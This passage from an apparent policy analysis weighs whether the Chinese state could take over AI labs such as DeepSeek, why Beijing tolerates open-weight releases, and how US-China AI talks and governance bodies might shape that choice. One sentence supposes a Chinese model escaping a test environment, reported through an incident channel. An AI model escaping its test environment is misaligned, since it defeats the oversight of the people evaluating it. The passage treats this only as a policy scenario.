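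That last protection is weak, because users can train it away. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original would censor. DeepSeek kept publishing weights afterward, which supports Webster's view that Beijing can tolerate this. Closing Chinese models would also do little against the hostile foreign forces Chen describes, because they have many other models to choose from.

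### What would limit a takeover?

Liang Wenfeng controls so many of DeepSeek's votes that officials could not quietly take it over through a shareholding. They would have to buy him out or pressure him. Other founders have less control, but public records show no state majority in any leading start-up.

The state would find it harder to take over DeepSeek's staff than its shares. Liang told investors that losing people was the company's greatest risk. In ChinaTalk's account of the leaked meeting, researchers rarely work overtime and choose at least half of their work, because Liang thinks pressure kills the curiosity that good research needs. A state institute that assigned tasks might keep the computers but lose this way of working. Travel limits can keep researchers in China but don't stop them from moving to ByteDance or losing interest.

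ChinaTalk compares Liang with Demis Hassabis, who sold DeepMind to Google and, according to a biography, later complained of being treated as just another employee. Google had money and chips to offer in return for control, while the Chinese state has money but chips are scarce.

The chip shortage could count for or against a takeover. It is the best argument for merging labs, because DeepSeek alone cannot afford enough chips to train a model as large as the American ones, and several labs together might come closer. But DeepSeek told investors it could get "noncompliant" chips elsewhere, and suppliers might be more wary of a lab that the state openly owned. Foreign customers would be more wary too. The House committees already compare Chinese models to Huawei equipment, and a takeover would make that comparison much more convincing.

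Different parts of the state would also want different things. The commerce ministry wants to control exports, while the industry ministry wants factories to use AI. Local governments have invested in local champions, as Shanghai has in StepFun, and would not want one moved to another city. These conflicts can slow a decision without preventing it. The commerce ministry and the planning commission attended the same meetings in July, so agencies can coordinate on AI when they need to.

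The main objection to this list is that the Party can override every item on it. In November 2020 regulators stopped the US$37 billion share sale of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, two days before trading was due to begin, and in January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant. New rules in 2021 forced companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profits, which destroyed most of a large industry within months. ChinaTalk stresses the Party's coercive power over a small lab. Liang's votes would not protect him from an order that the top leadership really wanted carried out.

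But in both of those cases, officials stopped or shrank a business. Taking over a lab would only make sense if it kept producing new ideas, which is harder to order than a shutdown or a cutback. The best counterexample is China's nuclear weapons programme, whose scientists worked under Party command and tested a bomb in 1964. However, they knew that a bomb could be built, and they had no rival employers to leave for. If China's leaders came to see frontier AI as a weapon of that kind, they might accept the loss of foreign users and some of the staff. They have given no public sign that they see it that way now, and directing a lab from outside would usually bring smaller losses than absorbing it.

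### How foreign choices feed in

In September 2026, China and the United States set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced systems, according to AsiaOne. They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group wrote in July, while the dialogue was taking shape, that safety was one of the few areas where the two countries' interests might begin to overlap.

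The incident channel could also increase oversight inside China, because officials in Beijing could not warn Washington that a Chinese model had escaped a test environment unless the lab told them first. John Quelch, the American president of Duke Kunshan University, told Ma that the two countries could cooperate on model testing and technical standards as well as incidents. Joint testing would require a Chinese body that could obtain models before release, and no such body is publicly known.

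The two governments would also have to agree on which AI risks to worry about. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), argues that Beijing fears people using AI to tear society apart more than it fears rogue AI killing everyone. She wants China to work with other countries on the threats both sides recognise. Cyberattacks are the clearest example of such a threat, since Chen and Anthropic described the danger in similar terms.

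Some Western proposals would need much more from Beijing. On 6 December Dario Amodei said the US industry should not pause AI development unless the pause was part of a global move that included China. In 2025 more than 200 AI researchers, former heads of state and others called for the United Nations to set binding red lines. A pause would have to cover training, which Chinese labs can currently do without a licence. To take part credibly, Beijing would have to know who was training what and be able to stop them. Western supporters of a global pause are therefore asking, in effect, for the Chinese state to have more control over its labs, though some of them might dislike how it used that control.

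Beijing has so far treated such proposals as attempts to preserve an American lead. Amodei's condition therefore leaves each side waiting for the other.

Meanwhile, China is building its own institution. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is meant to promote cooperation and global governance on AI. Schaefer sees it as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. Schaefer also notes that China's earlier attempts to set up such bodies have not been very successful, and that a wider range of countries would have to join before this one looked serious. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would respect the diversity it promises. For example, Taiwan is developing a language model based on its own data and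 script, and Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

The organisation gives Beijing a reason to keep sharing models, because members will expect something in return for joining. But it could also make selective sharing more attractive. According to Xinhua, the commerce ministry promised easier terms for exports of technology that members need for joint projects and training. That promise is worth little while anyone can download the best Chinese models. If Beijing stopped releasing the weights publicly, access through the organisation would become valuable, and China could decide who received it.

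American policy also affects Beijing's incentive to allow open release. If Washington barred Chinese models from more of the American economy, or if American companies published cheap open models of their own, Chinese labs would gain fewer users from openness and Beijing would give up less by ending it. Looser chip controls could have a similar effect, because a lab with enough chips can serve its customers itself and charge them, so it has less need to give the weights away.
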